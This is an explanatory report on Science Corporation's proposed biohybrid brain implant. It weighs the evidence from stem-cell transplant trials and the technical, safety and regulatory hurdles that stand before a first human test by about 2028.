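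Conditional approval allows a company to sell the Kyoto cells for a limited time while it collects more evidence. Nobody has yet shown that the cells work better than sham surgery, although Glorioso, in *The First Stem Cell Therapy for Parkinson's Is Here*, treats the approval as the arrival of a new therapy. None of the three trials had a control group, and neither did a 12-person South Korean trial that Chang, Na and colleagues (2025) report in *Phase 1/2a clinical trial of hESC-derived dopamine progenitors in Parkinson’s disease*. This is a serious weakness because expecting to improve can itself release dopamine in people with Parkinson's. In two American trials around 2000, fetal tissue did not beat sham surgery on the main measures, although earlier patients had seemed to benefit. Bemdaneprocel's Phase 3 trial should show whether stem-cell grafts do better.

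Neurona Therapeutics is testing NRTX-1001, an epilepsy treatment consisting of inhibitory neurons made from embryonic stem cells. A surgeon injects the cells once into the part of the brain where the seizures start, and patients take immune-suppressing drugs for about a year. In *Neurona Doses First Patient in CIRM-Funded Bilateral Epilepsy Cell Therapy Trial*, CIRM, the California agency that helps fund the work, reports a 92% reduction in seizures among people whose epilepsy affects one side of the brain, with no cognitive decline and no adverse events linked to the cells. The figure comes from a small trial without a control group. By late 2025, Neurona had treated its first patient on both sides of the brain and was planning a Phase 3 trial, a stage bemdaneprocel had already reached.

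These trials make it much more likely that human stem-cell neurons can survive in a patient's brain for years, but they provide no evidence about cells in a chip. All of the transplanted neurons were injected into the brain, where living tissue surrounded them and blood vessels could grow among them. Neurons in Science's wells would have living tissue on only one side. Science Corporation lists low oxygen and disrupted sugar supply among the dangers to these neurons, and says they may also need support cells in the device.

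None of these grafts had to carry detailed information either. A dopamine graft can help by steadily releasing one chemical, and an inhibitory graft by calming the tissue around it. Science Corporation says that in older cases, where doctors put neural tissue into one or two patients, the grafts often seemed to survive and connect, but "nothing noticeable typically changes with the patient." That is reassuring about safety, though it also suggests that extra neurons can join a brain without doing anything useful.

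### Rejection

A donor's cells carry proteins called HLA, which differ from person to person. The recipient's T cells recognise foreign HLA and attack the donor cells. The brain has some protection from such attacks, which may be why a year of immunosuppressive drugs has been enough for cell transplants in Parkinson's disease. Transplanted cells from one such therapy, bemdaneprocel, were still alive on scans at 18 months, six months after patients stopped the drugs, and the high-dose group kept improving.

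Science Corporation can't assume the same result. Its cells would lie just under the brain's outer membranes, which contain many more immune cells than the putamen does. A chip could also keep the surrounding tissue mildly inflamed. Neuralink's human neurons provoked a massive reaction in mice, although a human-to-mouse graft is a harsher test than a graft between two people.

The drugs would be particularly risky for the people most likely to want a brain-computer interface. Many people with ALS or a high spinal injury have weak breathing muscles and cannot cough properly, so an ordinary chest infection can kill them. One of the eight people in STEM-PD died from this kind of infection, though a single death doesn't give a reliable rate. A year of drugs might be justified for a treatment that slows or reverses a disease, but it is harder to justify for a device that competes with electrodes,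 which need no such drugs.

Using the patient's own cells would avoid most of the problem of immune rejection. Massachusetts General Hospital and McLean Hospital are each testing this in Parkinson's disease, with about eight and six participants. Science Corporation estimates that making a biohybrid implant this way would take many months and cost more than $1 million per patient, which might be acceptable for a first trial but not for a product. As a compromise, the Kyoto team used cells from a donor who had inherited Japan's most common set of HLA proteins from both parents. These cells match many people in Japan, but a more varied population would need many donors. The Kyoto patients also still took the immunosuppressant tacrolimus.

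Science is trying to make a single line of cells that anyone's immune system will ignore. The usual method is to delete the genes cells need to display HLA, so that T cells have nothing to recognise. Natural killer cells, another type of immune cell, attack cells that lack HLA, so researchers also add a protein such as CD47 that discourages attack. Deleting HLA should also help hide the opsin, which comes from algae or microbes and is foreign to any patient, because cells use HLA to display fragments of the proteins they make.

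The best human evidence comes from diabetes. *Engineered Islet Transplant Survives Without Immunosuppression in First-in-Human Trial* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that edited insulin-producing cells survived long term without immune-suppressing drugs. This shows that the approach can work in a person, which nobody knew when Science started editing its own cell line. But the first published results came from one man, who received the cells in his forearm. Neurons are more fragile, and surgeons can monitor or remove tissue much more easily in an arm than on the brain.

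### Tumours

Stem cells that fail to turn into neurons can keep dividing after a transplant and form a teratoma, a tumour containing several kinds of tissue. Brown and colleagues saw no teratomas in their mice, but this provides almost no evidence about the risk to patients, because the transplanted neurons came directly from embryonic brains and were not grown from stem cells.

The Parkinson's trials are more informative. Scans found no tumours in the 27 people who received bemdaneprocel, the Kyoto cells or STEM-PD, although the STEM-PD patient who died did not complete follow-up. Even if the three products are equally safe, zero cases in 27 people is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%. Most of these people have also been followed for only a year or two, and a slow-growing tumour could take longer to appear.

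Science's smaller dose would help. A chip like the one in the mice holds about 90,000 cells, one-sixtieth of what each patient in bemdaneprocel's high-dose group received. A million-neuron implant would hold about a fifth of that high dose.

Even so, testing for leftover stem cells is demanding. If one cell in 100,000 were a stem cell, a chip with 90,000 cells would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would have to test about 300,000 cells and find none. To show with the same confidence that the chance per chip is below 1%, it would have to test about 27 million and find none. This is feasible for a large frozen batch but not for cells made separately for each patient. These figures overstate the danger, because a single stem cell rarely produces a tumour in animals, but they show why regulators want very sensitive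 tests.

Editing could also spread a harmful mutation to every implant, because each round grows a new culture from one or a few cells. Stem cells pick up mutations as they divide, and those that make a cell grow faster tend to spread through the culture. If Science hides the cells from the immune system, the patient would also lose a natural defence against any that turned cancerous.

One remedy is to add a "suicide gene" that kills the cells when the patient takes a particular drug. Doctors could then stop a growth without operating. But a mutation could disable this gene as well, and killing a healthy graft would leave a chip full of dead cells on the brain.

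### Making human neurons respond to light

The virus that Brown and colleagues used to add the opsin gene missed some cells, and any virus left on a patient's chip could infect the brain.

Science could avoid both problems by inserting the gene into its stem-cell line, so that every neuron inherited it. The company would have to choose a place in the genome where the gene would stay active without disturbing other genes. Cells often shut down inserted genes as they mature, and the device could not send signals through a neuron that had stopped making opsin, even if the neuron were otherwise healthy.

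The only human evidence on opsins comes from the eye. In 2021, a team led by José-Alain Sahel reported on a 58-year-old man who had been blind for decades from retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that kills the retina's light-sensing cells. The team injected a virus carrying an opsin gene into one eye, which made some surviving retinal cells respond to amber light. The man wore goggles that turned a camera's image into pulses of that light. After months of training, he could find, touch and count objects on a table, but only with the goggles. The team saw no inflammation in the eye during more than a year of follow-up.

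Human nerve cells can make an opsin for at least a year and pass useful signals to the brain, which is encouraging for the biohybrid implant. But the cells in this experiment were the man's own, already connected to his brain by the optic nerve, and the eye tolerates foreign material unusually well. The experiment did not test the hardest step for Science Corporation, which is getting new connections to form.

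### Through the pia

In mice, the grafted fibres crossed the pia, the thin membrane on the brain's surface. The human pia is thicker, and the human cortex is two to four times as deep as a mouse's.

The chip also has to stay in close contact with the brain. In the mice, the researchers pressed it down with a metal arm while they cemented it to the skull. A surgeon could not safely press a hard chip into a human brain this way, because the brain is much larger, moves with every heartbeat and breath, and has a curved surface full of vessels. If fluid collected under the chip, new fibres would have to cross a gap with nothing to grow along.

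Surgeons could cut or strip the pia under the chip, but small arteries run along it and enter the cortex, so this could cause the bleeding that the surface design is meant to avoid. Enzymes that loosen the membrane's collagen have made it easier to insert electrodes in animals and might also let the neurons' fibres through. A softer, curved chip coated with proteins that neurons like to grow along would be gentler. Pigs or monkeys would be well suited to comparing these methods, because their brains are folded and their membranes are closer to a person's. Science Corporation has not published experiments with grafted neurons in either animal.

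### Heat from lamps and amplifiers

Nearly all the electricity an implant uses becomes heat. Engineers commonly limit a brain implant to about 40 milliwatts per square centimetre, which should keep the surrounding tissue from warming by more than about 1°C. For a chip 5 millimetres square, that limit is 10 milliwatts.

A rough estimate for the lamps starts from the mice. Brown and colleagues normally used 5 milliwatts of light, but some of the best performers could still do the task with 1 milliwatt. If that beam had spread to a circle 1 millimetre across, its intensity was about 1.3 milliwatts per square millimetre. The average power for one lamp per well is then

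P = N × I × a × f / e

where N is the number of lamps (118,000), I is the light intensity, a is the area of a well (0.000079 square millimetres), f is the share of time each lamp is on and e is the share of electricity that becomes light. Suppose each neuron receives five 10-millisecond flashes a second, so that f is 5%, and that e is also 5%, a plausible value for such small lamps. P is then about 12 milliwatts, slightly above the limit. At the 20 flashes a second that the mice received, it would be 48.

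The heat from the lamps therefore looks manageable, because shorter flashes, a more sensitive opsin or more efficient lamps could each cut it by more than half. Heat from recording could be harder to limit. If every well had its own amplifier using 1 microwatt, which is low for recording spikes, the amplifiers alone would produce 118 milliwatts, nearly 12 times the limit. Science expects stronger signals from grafted neurons, but it would still have to get below 0.1 microwatts per channel. It could also record from a changing selection of wells, as Columbia's chip does with its electrodes, but it would then read fewer neurons at once. A larger chip with the same spacing wouldn't help, because the heat would grow as fast as the area.

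### Taking the implant out

Removal may be the most neglected problem. Taking the chips out of mice often tore away large pieces of cortex, including blood vessels. In a living person, a similar removal could cause serious bleeding and the loss of any functions that depended on that tissue. Surgeons usually remove infected implants, and a patient might also need surgery if the electronics failed, a tumour appeared or the graft caused seizures. Participants in US trials can withdraw at any time, but withdrawing from this one might only mean turning the implant off. The consent form would have to make that clear.

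Removing the chip may go better in a patient than it did in the mice. The researchers cemented the chips to the skull and removed them with a drill and forceps after the mice had died and a preservative had stiffened their brains. A neurosurgeon could work slowly under a microscope and seal vessels along the way. But strong attachment is partly a sign that the graft has worked, because the fibres that carry signals also hold the chip to the brain.

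Science could design the electronics to detach from the layer that holds the cells, so a surgeon could remove a faulty or infected chip and leave the neurons behind. This would not help if the cells were the problem. A safer first test might use cortex that an epilepsy surgeon already planned to monitor for a week or two and then cut out. The surgeon would then remove the implant along with the tissue. Two weeks would be far too short for human neurons to form working connections, so the test could assess only safety.

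### Could the implant treat Parkinson's disease?

Günel hopes that joining transplanted cells to electronics could treat Parkinson's disease. A 2015 experiment gives the idea some support. Researchers gave mice with a form of the disease human dopamine neurons that light could silence. The grafts improved the animals' movement, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers turned on the light. A doctor who could adjust a graft this way might reduce its output when a patient developed dyskinesia and raise it when the patient became stiff.

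Science's design puts the cells in the wrong place to treat Parkinson's disease. Dopamine acts close to where a neuron releases it, and the putamen lies several centimetres below the surface where the chip would rest. This is why surgeons inject cells directly into the putamen, even though the neurons that die in Parkinson's have their cell bodies in the midbrain. An axon from a chip would have to cross the cortex and the white matter and then find the right target. Science Corporation has published an image of a long bundle of grafted axons running around one side of a brain, so its neurons can grow well beyond the chip in some conditions. The image does not show that they can reach a chosen structure in a brain as large as a person's.

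Science could change the design in one of three ways:

- It could guide dopamine axons down to the putamen through a prepared channel, as Cullen's group and the team at ETH Zurich are trying to do with other neurons. A surgeon would have to push the channel through several centimetres of brain.
- It could put cells, lamps and electrodes in the putamen itself. That would deliver dopamine where patients need it, but it would turn the implant into a penetrating device and make removal even harder.
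- It could keep the chip on the cortex and use ordinary excitatory neurons to influence the movement circuits from above. This fits the current design best, but it would no longer replace dopamine. Electrical stimulation of the motor cortex has given modest and inconsistent results in Parkinson's disease, and deep brain stimulation already works well for many patients.

The number of cells is less of an obstacle. Researchers often aim for about 100,000 surviving dopamine neurons on each side of the brain, close to what one chip could hold. An injection contains millions of progenitors, but most die or become other kinds of cell.

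The benefit of the electronics would also have to outweigh their extra risk. Bemdaneprocel's patients improved without a chip, and neither that trial nor the Kyoto one found the type of dyskinesia that fetal grafts had caused, which continues when patients stop their medication. If the Phase 3 trial confirms the benefit, it will be very hard to improve on a simple injection. Günel's idea would make most sense for patients whose grafts worked but needed frequent adjustment, and nobody yet knows whether there will be many of them. The successful Parkinson's grafts are good evidence for cell therapy but little evidence for a Parkinson's treatment that starts from the surface of the cortex.

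### Cells, a gene and a chip in one product

The FDA has separate centres for biological products and medical devices. A product that combines the two is called a combination product, and the FDA chooses which centre leads its review by the product's "primary mode of action", meaning the part expected to contribute most to the treatment. This is debatable for the biohybrid implant, because the electronics select and read the signals but the neurons connect to the brain. The cells also raise the least familiar safety questions, so the biologics centre would probably lead and consult the device centre. Science could ask for a formal decision, which the FDA must give within 60 days.

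If the biologics centre led the review, Science would normally submit a single investigational new drug application covering the cells, the inserted genes and the chip, with the same 30-day wait as for a device application. Because the cells carry new genes, the agency would also treat them as a gene therapy. For permanently edited cells, it generally recommends following patients for up to 15 years, three times as long as Science had existed by 2026. A credible trial would need a plan, and money set aside, for looking after patients if the company failed.

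Part of the regulatory route to a full biohybrid implant has a precedent, although The Next Web describes the route as territory that no company has mapped. In March 2025, the FDA approved Encelto, a tiny capsule of genetically modified human cells that surgeons place in the eye to slow a rare retinal disease. Its maker, Neurotech, therefore had to satisfy the agency about living cells, an added gene and an implanted container, much as Science will. But Encelto's cells release a protein from behind a membrane and don't grow into the patient, the capsule has no electronics, and a surgeon can remove it.

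The combination also creates two practical problems. A company can freeze bemdaneprocel, test it for weeks and ship it when a hospital needs it, but Brown and colleagues loaded their chips the day before surgery. Unless Science can freeze neurons inside a finished chip, it will have to deliver each living device within days of filling it, before slower tests for contamination have finished. It would also need a way to count the live cells in a chip without killing them. Both problems are solvable, since hospitals already use other cell therapies with very short shelf lives, but the application would have to address them.

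### Is 16 months realistic?

Hodak's hope of testing the living-neuron device in a person by about March 2028 depends mainly on how far the unpublished work has got. The final steps alone could take most of the time. These are rough estimates:

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Tumour and safety study in animals, using the final cells | 6 to 12 months |
| Analysing the results and preparing the application | 2 to 3 months |
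| FDA review, if the agency raises no objection | 1 month |
| Hospital approval, recruitment and surgery | 1 to 3 months |

The total is 10 to 19 months. Some steps can overlap, but Science would still need to have mostly finished its cell line and chip when Hodak spoke, in November 2026. If a later test led the company to change the cells, it might have to repeat the tumour study, which would delay the date by most of a year.

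There is little public evidence that the company is so close. In 2024, Science Corporation rated the technology as less mature than other approaches. Since then, it has not published results showing human neurons in a chip, a chip that both shines light on grafted cells and records from them, or safe removal from a living animal. Dina reported that in November 2026 the company was still designing the first human trials. Companies often keep results like these private until they apply to the FDA, so Science may have done this work without publishing it. The new funding should also allow it to run studies in parallel. Even so, a full biohybrid implant in a patient by March 2028 looks unlikely.

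A reduced version of the device might be ready by the planned date. Hodak spoke of a test in one person but did not say whether the device would have all its lamps and electrodes or how long it would stay in place. Placing a small patch of edited neurons on cortex that a surgeon was about to remove would count as a first human test and would need much less engineering than the full device. The FDA would still want the tumour data, because a few edited cells might remain in the brain after the surgery.
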